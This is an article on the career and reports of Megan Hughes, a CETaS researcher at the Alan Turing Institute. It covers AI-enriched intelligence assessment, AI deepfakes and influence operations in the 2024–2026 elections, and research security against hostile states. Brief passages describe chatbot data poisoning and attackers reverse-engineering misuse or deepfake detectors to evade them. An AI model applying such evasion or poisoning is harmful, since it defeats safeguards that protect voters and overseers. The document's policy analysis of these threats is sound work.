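# Megan Hughes: career and research on AI and national security at the Alan Turing Institute

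## Career, role at the Turing Institute and early reports

Megan Hughes works in London as a research associate at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), the Alan Turing Institute's policy centre for national security. She studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects both the craft of intelligence work and the information environment (the media and channels through which people learn about the world).

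UK officials are the main audience for this work. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares intelligence assessments for ministers, commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), by Hughes, Carter and colleagues. The technology news site DIGIT has since credited Hughes as lead author of a report on the security of UK AI research. In *How Worried Should We Be About Hostile State AI Collaboration?*, it also credited her as lead author of a report on AI cooperation between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

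### CETaS and the Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It launched CETaS in June 2022 to inform UK security policy with interdisciplinary research. For the two CETaS reports from early 2024 that list Hughes as an author, the researchers interviewed officials and outside experts and tested ideas on them in workshops. Both reports end with recommendations, most of them for named public bodies. Several authors were outsiders, including a serving diplomat and a law lecturer. The interviewees stayed anonymous, which was probably necessary to get intelligence staff to talk at all, but readers can't tell who said what.

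In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair to demand that the institute put defence and national security at the core of its work. Kyle suggested that the new focus might require different executives and that the institute's funding might be reviewed. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced in September 2025 that she would step down. The demand mattered most to the parts of the institute that worked on subjects such as health and the environment, and less to CETaS, which already worked only on national security.

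### From RAND Europe to CETaS

Before she joined the institute, Hughes was an analyst in the defence and security research group at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American policy research organisation RAND. According to the author note in Stockwell, Hughes and colleagues' *The Future of Biometric Technology for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2024), she led projects there on subjects including the effect of emerging technologies on the information environment, and disinformation and conspiracy theories in Europe. According to the same note, her research informed policy at the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence, the European Commission and the United Nations Development Programme. CETaS's author notes do not give her education or start date, but they show that she was at the centre by March 2024.

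That earlier post makes it all but certain that she is the Megan Hughes credited on two RAND Europe reports. Hughes is fourth of five authors on Black, Lucas and colleagues' *Command and Control in the Future: Grappling with Complexity* (2024), the first of four concept papers for the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank. According to RAND Europe's project page, the ministry wanted ideas to inform its thinking and experiments on how commanders will direct forces, and on how the armed forces could work with other departments and with allies to decide faster or better than an opponent from 2030 onwards. Hughes is third of five authors on the other report, Thue, Slapakova and colleagues' 101-page *Cultural and Technological Change in the Future Information Environment*, whose subject closely fits the description of her RAND projects.

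Her first CETaS report, written with Stockwell and others, was on a different subject. They examined how UK law should treat biometric technology, which measures bodies or behaviour, as police forces move beyond matching fingerprints and faces. Newer systems are meant to estimate a person's age or read their emotions, and Stockwell and colleagues argued that the law does too little to separate these from methods with a sound scientific record. They interviewed 35 experts and surveyed 662 people. About 60% of those surveyed were comfortable with police using biometrics to identify people, as facial recognition does, but only 29% were comfortable with systems that infer what someone is thinking or feeling, such as polygraphs. Because the sample mirrored the UK population, it included just 18 Black respondents, too few to say much about a group with particular reason to care about errors in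 facial recognition, so the team called for a large separate survey of minorities. They also recommended a public register of police deployments and a ban on police use of any contested system that failed independent testing. Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, welcomed the report in *Commissioner welcomes CETaS report*, particularly its advice that any UK reform respect the separate legal frameworks of the devolved administrations. He was hardly neutral, since the report had cited his own criticism of the existing rules.

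### Trust and uncertainty in intelligence assessments

Analysts who write intelligence assessments for ministers weigh many kinds of source, add professional judgement, and have to convey how sure the reader should be. Hughes and colleagues asked what changes when one of those sources is a machine-learning model, including whether ministers need to know and how to word it if they do. They use the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for any insight derived wholly or partly from machine learning, such as from large language models.

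The worry goes back to the Iraq war. In 2004 Lord Butler's review of the prewar intelligence found that several key judgements had not properly reflected the limits of the evidence behind them. The government's response included a new office, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. Its standards require an analyst's work to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely.

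AI can bring some of those standards into conflict. It can make analysts' work more comprehensive by finding patterns they might miss in data too large for people to read, but they may be unable to explain how the model reached its answer, which makes the work impossible to audit. A model tuned to familiar data can also keep searching the same kind of data when the relevant information is elsewhere. Checking every output by hand would help, but it would use up the time the model saved. Errors can also build up when one model's output feeds into another, and Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of models got worse over time as the data they processed drifted away from their training data.

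Human biases add to the problem. One of the report's examples is anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information received. An early AI-based warning of an imminent attack could continue to influence leaders' view of the threat after human analysts had judged the risk to be lower.

The study ran from June 2023 to January 2024. After a literature review, the team held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. Then 16 senior officials from across government took part in a tabletop exercise, working through a fictional high-stakes scenario about election security. Their evidence included the output of an invented but technically plausible classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories.

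The officials treated the classifier with far more suspicion than they would normally show an intelligence source. All of them were uneasy about a model whose workings nobody could interpret, and they wanted secret or open sources to back it up. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. The output was enough to start an investigation but not, by itself, to justify drastic action. A minority pressed for technical detail, such as how the developers had trained and evaluated the model. Others struggled to follow, and one participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The officials who understood the technology led the conversation, and the rest dropped out of parts of it.

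That last observation is arguably the most useful result of the exercise, because a committee can fail in this way however good the model is. The evidence on trust is weaker. It comes from 16 people in one session, and the authors warn of the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know someone is watching. The authors describe no comparison group that faced the same scenario with a human source instead of the classifier, so the extra suspicion is measured only against an impression of what is usual in government.

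The paper proposes a procedure called dimensionality reduction for deciding what information about a model should reach the minister. The analyst starts with the model's error rates, its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct), its recall (the share of real cases that it catches) and the origin of its training data. The analyst reduces these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then combines them into a single rating of "statistical confidence". This rating would help to settle the wording of the assessment. It would feed into two tools that UK analysts already use, the Probability Yardstick, which ties words such as "likely" to fixed ranges of probability, and a separate statement of how much confidence they have in a judgement.

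The scheme suits busy readers, but it fits poorly with the lesson of Iraq. Butler complained that caveats had not reached the people who needed them, and this procedure removes detail at every step by design. Past consistency is also a doubtful guide to a model that has begun to drift, and the authors give no formula for combining it with accuracy. As a safeguard, they propose a plain assessment for everyone, with technical annexes for those who ask. But an official who feels too ignorant to decide is also the least likely to ask for an annex.

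Hughes and colleagues reject labelling every use of AI. Mentioning a tool that only helped to corroborate a source might distract the reader or give the tool undue weight. The case for disclosure is much stronger when the whole conclusion depends on the model being right. Participants generally thought that simply stating that AI had been used would be enough in most cases, since the analyst remains responsible for checking the model's accuracy and error rates.

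The report makes six recommendations. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment should write guidance that sets a standard vocabulary for AI-related uncertainty and says when an assessment must disclose the use of AI. Assessment bodies should adopt the layered format. The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should identify analysts' training needs, and decision-makers and their staff should get a basic grounding in AI. Short, optional expert briefings should come immediately before high-stakes meetings, which partly addresses the problem of officials who do not ask. The last and most demanding recommendation is a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis, with each organisation testing whether a given system suits a given problem. At the time, according to the report, the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards for such systems.

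The order in which officials acted on these would matter a good deal. The authors say training should build decision-makers' trust in assessments informed by AI. That goal is sensible only if the systems deserve trust, and accreditation would show whether they do. If training came first, ministers could become more confident without having better reason to be. The authors also expect officials to demand less assurance as AI becomes part of daily life, but familiarity has no bearing on whether a model is reliable.

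The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ called the report "groundbreaking" in their foreword. Their organisations had a stake in it, and their praise does not show that anyone carried out the recommendations. The report is unclassified, so it leaves out how far the assessment community was already using AI.

### Co-authors and joint credits

Sam Stockwell, who also came to CETaS from RAND, was Hughes's most frequent co-author in 2024. He was first author of the biometrics report, and the two then wrote *Looking Forward* (2024), a magazine article on how police might use biometric systems to spot concealed weapons or hostile reconnaissance in crowds. They also wrote the May 2024 briefing on AI and the UK general election with Phil Swatton and Katie Bishop, according to *AI's Growing Hand in Modern Elections* (2024), a That Tech Dive blog post.

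The other two co-authors on biometrics were Carolyn Ashurst, who studies algorithmic fairness at the Turing Institute, and Nóra Ní Loideáin, a law lecturer at the University of London. Hughes wrote *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* with Richard Carter, a computer scientist who runs a company specialising in teaming people with machines; Amy Harland, a diplomat who was working on the Foreign Office's digital transformation; and Alexander Babuta, the director of CETaS. At RAND Europe she wrote the command-and-control paper with James Black, Rebecca Lucas, John Kennedy and Harper Fine, and the study of the information environment with Kristin Thue, Linda Slapakova, Abby Fraser and Maria Chiara Aquilino. She later co-wrote the research security report with academics at Cardiff University (2025).

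A credit on a report like these shows that Hughes took part in the work and put her name to the result, but not which passages she wrote or which ideas were hers. Carter and Babuta had already published on AI in intelligence analysis, and the 2024 report draws heavily on those papers. Both CETaS reports carry a notice that the views are those of the authors and not necessarily of the institute, so the views are attributed to the authors jointly. It is fair to say that Hughes co-signed a call to accredit AI systems, but it is unclear whether she would have put it first or worded it that way. The officials' distrust of opaque models was a finding from the researchers' interviews, and Hughes may or may not share it.

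Press quotations need the same care. Hughes co-authored the election study, but the remarks quoted in The Independent are those of its lead author, Stockwell. On research security, ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* quotes Hughes herself calling on academia and government to support a "long overdue culture change". This is direct evidence of her view, but she made the comment to publicise a joint report, so it is a better guide to what she chose to stress than to any disagreement she may have had with her co-authors.

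## AI and elections: the reports of 2024

Generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) became cheap and widely available just before 2024, when more than 2 billion people voted. Landi (2023), in *AI among biggest threats to next UK general election*, reported a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, that AI threatened UK elections. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later compared that warning with the evidence.

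Recent incidents had given people some reason to worry. In October 2023 fake audio clips of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, spread on X. The platform refused to remove them, and some reached 1.5 million views, according to the news site TechInformed. In January 2024 a robocall in Joe Biden's cloned voice asked people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The street magician who made the recording said it had taken 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

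CETaS published three reports in 2024 under the shared title *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shape what a public believes or does. Hughes was second author, after Sam Stockwell, of *The Threat to the UK General Election* in May and *Safeguarding Future Elections* in November. They wrote the November report with Swatton, Zhang, Hall and Kieran. Stockwell's January 2025 submission to a parliamentary committee, *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, lists him as the sole author of the September report, *Threat Analysis of the 2024 UK and European Elections*.

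### The briefing before the UK election

The May report appeared five weeks before the UK voted. Its four authors used recent elections and academic literature to draw up a timeline of the campaign, showing officials when each threat was likely to appear and how much time they would have to prevent it. In the weeks before polling, someone might spread a false claim that a candidate had withdrawn. During voting, AI-written news articles might mislead people about where or when to vote. Afterwards, bots might spread claims of fraud, backed by deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings and images) that appeared to show ballot stuffing. The authors also sorted threats by target, identifying attacks on election infrastructure, such as AI-written phishing emails to election officials.

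A political party has weeks to rebut a lie told early in a campaign, but British broadcasters face restrictions on what they can report on polling day, so a fake that appears that morning could go unanswered for hours. Horton (2024), in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election*, reported that the researchers wanted new press guidance, particularly for polling day, voluntary agreements by political parties on the use of AI in campaigning, and exercises in which officials rehearse their response to a deepfake of a candidate. Little of this needed a new law, which was sensible with five weeks left before the election.

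The researchers identified AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, or about 17%. Each election counted once, whether it had one fake clip or hundreds. The 112 included elections due later in 2024, which had had little time to attract interference, so the share among elections already held was probably higher. Stockwell, in The Strategist's *AI disinformation*, later referred to findings from 18 elections other than the UK's. If the UK's was the nineteenth, it was included before the vote took place.

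Such a tally cannot show how many people saw a fake or whether any of them believed it. It also depends on what journalists and researchers found, and they could easily miss a clip in a private messaging group or in a language that few fact-checkers understand.

The authors compared election results with opinion polls and found no clear sign that AI had changed who won any election. This test would catch only a large shift, because polls are often off by a few points. It would also miss the effect of a fake that circulated early enough to move the polls along with the vote.

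### The UK campaign

Stockwell's September report, which counted viral cases instead of elections, found 16 in the UK campaign and 11 in the European and French elections combined, according to a Euractiv article reposted as ECCI's *Cyber security ـ AI impacted EU elections* (2024). Most of the UK cases came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. A Russian-linked operation called CopyCop used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to weaken British support for military aid to Ukraine. Its operators left their prompts in many of the articles. Few readers engaged with the articles, although Russian media influencers shared some with tens of thousands of followers.

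Harm to individuals was easier to document. People made deepfake pornography of female politicians, and many of the women said it had distressed them. Stockwell told the parliamentary committee that more such cases could deter women from standing for office, and cited a piece Hughes wrote in August 2024, *How Technology Can Enable Violence Against Women and Girls*. It is the only work cited in that submission that is credited to Hughes alone, so it is better evidence of her own interests than either joint report.

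### The US election and the November report

In the United States, the authors found far more viral AI disinformation than in the year's earlier elections, but still called the volume moderate. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised their evidence in *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. Smears were the most common type of disinformation. One fake video showed Kamala Harris making derogatory comments about Donald Trump, and another showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate him.

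Bot farms, which are networks of automated accounts, posed as American voters. Accounts linked to Russia spread misinformation about the war in Ukraine, and accounts linked to China amplified conspiracy theories about the attempts on Trump's life. The China-linked accounts also ran polls on campaign issues, which let them collect demographic details that could help target voters later. False endorsements of Trump attributed to Taylor Swift and Martin Luther King, who died in 1968, seemed to come mainly from Americans. When Biden announced on television that he was leaving the race, some people insisted that the real address was a fake, citing the colour of his skin.

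For the study, CETaS commissioned an analysis of how three of the best-known deepfakes spread. Human influencers did more than bots to spread them. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Harris all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans who had shared misleading content before, and its spread peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. The ten accounts that did most to spread the Secret Service clip included three US news providers and a fact-checking organisation. All four clearly reported that the clip was fake, but their reports also showed it to more people.

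Stockwell, Hughes and colleagues found no measurable effect on the US result. The Euractiv article that ECCI reposted says this was because there was too little data, so the finding does not show that the effect was zero. In one survey, 48% of US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. But people are poor judges of what influenced their own vote, and the researchers thought it more likely that the fakes had reinforced existing beliefs. However, the tracking data cover the accounts that spread the clips, such as the partisans who shared the Harris parody, and the wider audience may have been less committed.

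### Four areas of action

The November recommendations follow a false story from its creation to its audience, under four headings that Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, set out for a security magazine:

- **Curtailing generation:** the government should automatically embed provenance records, which show where a file came from and how anyone has edited it, in its own digital content.
- **Constraining dissemination:** the government should coordinate benchmarks for tools that detect deepfakes.
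- **Counteracting engagement:** the Independent Press Standards Organisation, a press regulator, should revise its guidance on reporting major incidents to cover viral disinformation.
- **Empowering society:** social media platforms should have to give trusted researchers access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns.

The press guidance responds to the Secret Service case. Access to data is arguably the most important of the four measures, because without it nobody can settle whether deepfakes change votes. Provenance records are weaker. They can help readers confirm that a government video is genuine, but they don't stop others from making fakes, and most people will never check them.

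The authors also proposed a more contentious change to electoral law, which already bans false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct. They would extend the ban to disinformation more broadly, including false claims about a party's policies. Courts would then have to rule on what a policy means, possibly during a campaign.

### Does it matter if no result changed?

The series starts from the lack of any measured effect of AI on election results. Stockwell told Parliament there were two reasons for this. AI produced little of the misleading content compared with influencers and politicians, and people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. The series argues that a fake can still do damage without changing votes, because it can bring abuse on the person it depicts and leave voters unsure which material is real. Fear of fakes can also do damage.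 During the UK campaign, a candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited, so people wrongly claimed the candidate did not exist, and the candidate received online abuse. The series concludes that governments should act now rather than wait for a stolen election, and should target disinformation in general because much of the problem has little to do with AI.

The claim that AI is eroding trust is weakly supported. The evidence comes largely from users who said they could not tell whether something was authentic. This shows that some people were confused, but showing that trust had fallen across the electorate would take surveys from before and after. Hughes and her co-authors require a measurable effect before concluding that AI changed votes, yet they accept examples as evidence that it is eroding trust. Their case on harm to candidates is much firmer, since the victims can describe it.

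Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, think the danger AI poses to elections is overstated. They argue that mass persuasion is hard whatever the tool, and cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on votes in US general elections at zero. Meta also reported that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms during the 2024 elections. Simon and Altay argue that if fakes had swayed large numbers of voters, there would be traces in polling errors or voter engagement. They rule out strong, measurable effects but accept that there may be subtle ones.

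Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections from a database kept by the magazine WIRED, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They think demand for falsehoods matters more than supply, because people seek out falsehoods that suit their views, and extra ones mostly reach the same partisans. This argument is persuasive for single clips but less so for bot farms, where AI lets one operator run a great many accounts at once.

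*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the shortage of deceptive fakes. It found that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it for promotion, to limit the legal and reputational risks. If this is right, the restraint of 2024 depended partly on the threat of punishment, which supports the CETaS researchers' interest in deterrence.

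The two sides agree on nearly all the facts, and Simon and Altay quote Stockwell's September count to support their case, but they disagree about priorities. Simon and Altay believe that attention to AI distracts from worse threats to elections, such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials, and that alarm about AI may itself lower trust in democracy. They also describe a "window of opportunity effect", in which people feel they must act immediately, before a new technology becomes entrenched. CETaS's publicity fits that description rather well, since Stockwell wrote of "a golden window of opportunity" to protect future elections.

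The CETaS authors had set out their answer before Simon and Altay published. They agreed that hype does harm, and Alexander Babuta, the centre's director, said that fear of interference could be as damaging as malicious content. But they saw early signs of damage, and more elections were coming. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports their warning that "complacency must not creep into government decision-making". Stockwell added that the danger may be greater in local contests, where voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching. Simon and Altay's evidence is mostly about national elections, so it does not address that point.

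The sceptics are right about AI's effect on votes in 2024, and the CETaS researchers largely agree with them. The proposed remedies are easier to defend than the alarm, because better press guidance and access to platform data would be worth having even if people had made every fake with editing software instead of AI.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

Stockwell (2025) is the sole author of CETaS's next study of the subject, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, which reviews a year with more than 100 national elections. Stockwell found that people had used AI for financial scams, for attempts to lower turnout and for more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. The conduct of some political parties made matters worse, as did data poisoning, in which someone plants false material where a chatbot will absorb it and repeat it to users.

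One case from 2025 closely matched a threat on the May 2024 timeline. During Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake video showed Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn and that the vote was cancelled. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, reported that Vijay Rangarajan, the chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, expected a similar fake in Britain to sway a significant number of votes. The commission is developing a system to warn candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of posting. Connolly won, which is little evidence for Rangarajan's prediction, but a fake that cost her some votes could have decided a closer race.

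Foreign operators have also become more careful since CopyCop. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets had already published some of the stories. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) described that case and an independent study by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute. Between February and August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues tested popular chatbots on common election falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines. The chatbots consistently disputed these claims, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a clip is real may well get a wrong answer.

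The Brennan Center tested chatbots rather than voters, so the question of whether AI affects election results remains open. After the US midterms, Bode and Groome wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) that fundamental questions remained about the technology's reliability and effectiveness.

Later events lend some support to Stockwell's warning about local politics. In *Big Tech is failing our democracy*, Monaghan (2026) described an AI-generated video that falsely showed a Scottish Labour councillor making inflammatory comments about refugees. Meta left the video online until its Oversight Board ordered it removed. Monaghan also cited a survey taken after England's May 2026 elections, in which one in ten people said they had seen a deepfake, a figure that excludes anyone who saw one and believed it was real.

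In December 2026 UK ministers rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians, saying there was no failsafe way to tell whether content was made with AI (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). The detection benchmarks that Stockwell, Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024 are directly relevant to that objection because they would measure how often each tool is wrong.

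## Hostile states and AI: the reports on research security and on cooperation between adversaries

In April 2024 MI5, the UK's domestic security service, briefed university vice-chancellors on how hostile states were stealing intellectual property. ITPro reported that China was apparently the main culprit. In March 2025 CETaS published *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem*, which Hughes wrote with the Cardiff academics. The report covers research security, the measures that protect research from theft, espionage and harmful use by hostile states or their partners. The DIGIT article *UK's AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds* describes it as the first study of its kind to focus on AI. Hughes and her co-authors consider China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the greatest threats and make 13 recommendations to government and academia.

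### Why AI research attracts hostile states

The report gives three reasons for singling out AI, which Mark Say summarised for the news site UKAuthority in *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*. Researchers often train models on sensitive datasets, and a state that obtained the data could gain insights that affect defence planning and intelligence work. Much of the research is also dual-use, meaning it has a legitimate civilian purpose but can serve military or hostile ends. Finally, attackers can reverse-engineer defensive tools. For example, someone who obtains a system for detecting AI misuse can study what it detects and learn to avoid it.

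Reverse engineering is the most awkward of these for universities, because it puts research meant to improve security at risk. For example, a forger with a copy of a deepfake detector, the kind of tool Stockwell, Hughes and colleagues wanted the government to benchmark, can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. Dual use is a weaker guide to what needs protection, because it covers a large share of AI research, including much that no hostile state would try to steal.

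### Obstacles in universities

Journals often reject papers that come without data and code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*. Hughes and her co-authors think such practices "embed an inherent vulnerability in academic culture". Other scientists need the data and code to check a result properly, but a hostile state can download the same files. Informal collaboration adds to the problem because researchers discuss early-stage work with peers at other institutions, often before there is any contract for a university's research office to examine.

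Formal partnerships need research security checks, which can take more staff time than other kinds of due diligence because there is so much to consider. Academics and support staff also struggle to get guidance because so many government departments have a role. Some of the rules, such as export controls, are law, but much of the rest is non-binding advice. Academics who follow this advice lose time and perhaps a partner, though they might never face any consequences for ignoring it.

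Awareness of the threat also varies between universities. Academics often have to judge the risks of their own projects, and early on they may have little idea what their methods will eventually make possible.

The last obstacle is a lack of money. Academics short of funding have a reason to accept it from dubious sources, and poorly paid ones may leave for organisations that exploit their expertise, some possibly linked to hostile states. Better training would do little about this, because a researcher who understands the risk may still need the grant.

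### Who would have to act

Three public bodies feature heavily in the recommendations. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises organisations on protection against state threats. The Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT) advises universities on the national-security risks of international partnerships. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main public funder of research. The principal recommendations are as follows:

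| Who must act | What Hughes and her co-authors want |
|---|---|
| Government | Regular guidance from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on which foreign institutions are high-risk; money to expand RCAT; standard terms for research grants; action to keep AI talent in British universities |
| NPSA | Declassified case studies of threats that the authorities have stopped; briefings for publishers and journals, with the National Cyber Security Centre |
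| UKRI | Grants for work on research security |
| Universities | NPSA-accredited training for new staff and postgraduate research students; a shared repository of due diligence; committees to scrutinise risky research |
| Journals and publishers | A standard risk assessment for AI research before publication |

This is one of the most demanding proposals because it would make the training a condition of grant funding. Such training has been largely voluntary, but under the recommendation a university that didn't train its people could lose access to research money. The requirement could ensure that people attend, though it probably wouldn't ensure that they use good judgement.

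The repository, hosted by a trusted organisation such as UKRI or the representative body Universities UK, would record the risks that universities had found in possible partners and the decisions they had made. At present two universities may investigate the same foreign laboratory separately. Sharing the results would save work, especially for small institutions without specialist staff. But one university's mistaken refusal could put off the others, so the host would need a way to correct entries. Universities that compete for partners and funding may also be reluctant to share what they know.

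The risk assessment before publication would have to be standard across the major journals, because a journal that acted alone could lose authors to its rivals. Even then it might come too late, because AI researchers often post papers online before journals review them. Much of the field also publishes through conferences. TechRadar's *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research* says the report recommends scrutiny committees for research-intensive universities. These committees could step in earlier, while a team is still deciding what to release.

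Publishing case studies would cost far less than any of this and may do more to change minds, because academics have been asked to guard against a threat they rarely see described in detail. But a detailed account of a foiled theft could reveal how the security services found out about it.

### Openness, burden and academic freedom

Universities had been complaining about research security policy for years. HEPI (2022), a higher education think tank, found that they wanted to minimise threats but were unsure what the government meant by "national security". Moore argued for funding in *Universities need additional support to protect international collaborations from espionage threats*, and wrote that the Russell Group of research-intensive universities wanted a fund like Canada's. That fund provides Ca$125 million (£74 million) over five years, divided according to how much research each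 university does. Canadian universities have spent it on safer laboratories, cybersecurity and in-house security teams.

Those complaints accept the aim but dispute the terms, while academics' objections go further. *Building resilience in international research collaboration*, from the Manchester Institute of Innovation Research, describes a University of Manchester project on how UK academics see and respond to the risks. The project's report, published in September 2026, found that academics were critical of the tighter measures and said these can have a "chilling effect" on collaboration, according to Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026). Dr Hüsch told a UK Parliament committee that recent measures "primarily impose administrative hurdles for researchers" and suggested more frequent public warnings about specific threats.

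Hughes publicly called for academia and government to "strike the right balance between academic freedom and protecting this vital asset". She and her co-authors want academics to see security as part of good research, and they propose practical help alongside the new duties, including a larger RCAT and grants from UKRI. Their Cardiff partners put more of the blame on government. In Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), Annie Benzie of the university's security and crime institute criticised the disconnect between the measures government enforces and how it explains the available support.

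This is a good answer to the complaint about burden, since a list of high-risk institutions and a well-staffed advice team would spare academics a lot of work. It is less convincing on openness, because researchers cannot use a call for balance to decide whether to release a particular dataset. A scrutiny committee would have to decide case by case, and without clear criteria a cautious one might block work that posed little danger.

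Culture change may also be harder in AI than its advocates assume. Neil Ashdown, who works in security research, gave nuclear science as a model in *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security*, a December 2025 commentary for RUSI, the London defence think tank. Nuclear scientists generally understand how others could misuse their work, and they take care over what they put online and whom they work with. But nuclear material is obviously dangerous and states tightly control access to it, while AI researchers work with code that anyone can copy and commonly build their reputations by sharing it.

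### Research security since the report

Ashdown's commentary gives some support to Hughes and her co-authors' diagnosis. He cited a separate RUSI report that also found academics had little incentive to consider national security, and another study in which only a minority saw research as under threat. That study treated academics' satisfaction with their own precautions as a sign that others had exaggerated the danger. Ashdown concluded instead that the government had failed to convince them. The survey doesn't show which interpretation is right, since academics may be confident because they are safe or because they have not noticed a problem.

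Ashdown wanted named examples. In April 2024 three Chinese officials threatened employees of Sheffield Hallam University and demanded that it stop a research project, but the press did not report the case until November 2025. It involved intimidation, so it is not direct evidence of the theft of AI research, but it shows how long a serious incident can stay out of public view. Ashdown also warned that universities were handing research security to compliance teams, who might treat it as a box-ticking exercise. Mandatory training carries the same risk.

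RCAT's own figures suggest that universities want advice. The UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026), an update from March 2026, reports that the team had engaged more than 155 research institutions and managed over 500 cases since March 2022. AI was among the most common topics. The team had 19 staff, including 13 advisers, or about one adviser for every 12 institutions. In a 2025 survey, institutions reported more confidence and more formal policies than in 2023, but the survey covered only institutions already in contact with RCAT and relied on their own assessments. Academics may also ignore a good university policy. The update does not mention the CETaS report, which came out when the advice service was already three years old.

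In February 2026 a minister, Baroness Smith of Malvern, said the government was investing £3 million to strengthen existing support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education* (2026). That is about 4% of the Canadian fund, though the Canadian fund covers five years. The government was also preparing the UK's first Research Security Strategy, which had not been published by late September 2026.

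UK policy towards China has meanwhile been mixed. In November 2025 the UK announced closer scientific cooperation with China in fields such as climate, astronomy, health and agriculture, but the list did not include AI. But a few months later MI5 reportedly gathered more than 70 vice-chancellors to warn them about intimidation and censorship by hostile states, according to a commentary on WiredGov.

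DSIT was supposed to issue the guidance on high-risk institutions, but Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) reported the decision to close it in July 2026. Its research brief passed to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Salmon (2026), in *Chris McDonald sets out the government’s innovation priorities*, described the new department's priorities as competitiveness and less bureaucracy, so it may be difficult to win support there for new security checks.

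On 30 September 2026 MI5 issued an "espionage alert" about the China General Technology Research Institution, which it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Hughes and her co-authors had wanted DSIT to do something similar by publicly naming high-risk institutions. MI5 had identified more than 100 academics who contributed to projects that the institution funded, on subjects including AI, cybersecurity and covert communications. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) explained that the publicity matters legally because the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to materially assist a foreign intelligence service if a person ought reasonably to know that their conduct would do so. After the alert, a researcher who takes this institution's money can hardly claim to be unaware of the alleged link.

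The alert also exposed a gap that Wonkhe pointed out: the UK has no national database of international research collaborations, and it is very hard to trace the ultimate source of an overseas partner's funding. A shared repository might narrow this gap once one university had found the connection, but it would not help if the money came through a respectable Chinese university and nobody had traced it.

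In *China and the UK economy* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have since called for better resourcing of research security to prevent the transfer of sensitive technology to China. According to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026), the present system is so slow that cautious universities have to give up "potentially valuable" collaborations. This suggests that security need not come at the expense of openness, since a university that can get a quick, informed answer can accept a safe partner it might otherwise have turned down. The case for expanding RCAT is therefore stronger than the case for most of the new duties on academics.

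### Cooperation between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

The other CETaS report on which Hughes was lead author is about whether the same four states are helping one another to develop or use AI for hostile purposes, and what that could mean for the UK. Analysts often call these states CRINK, from their initials.

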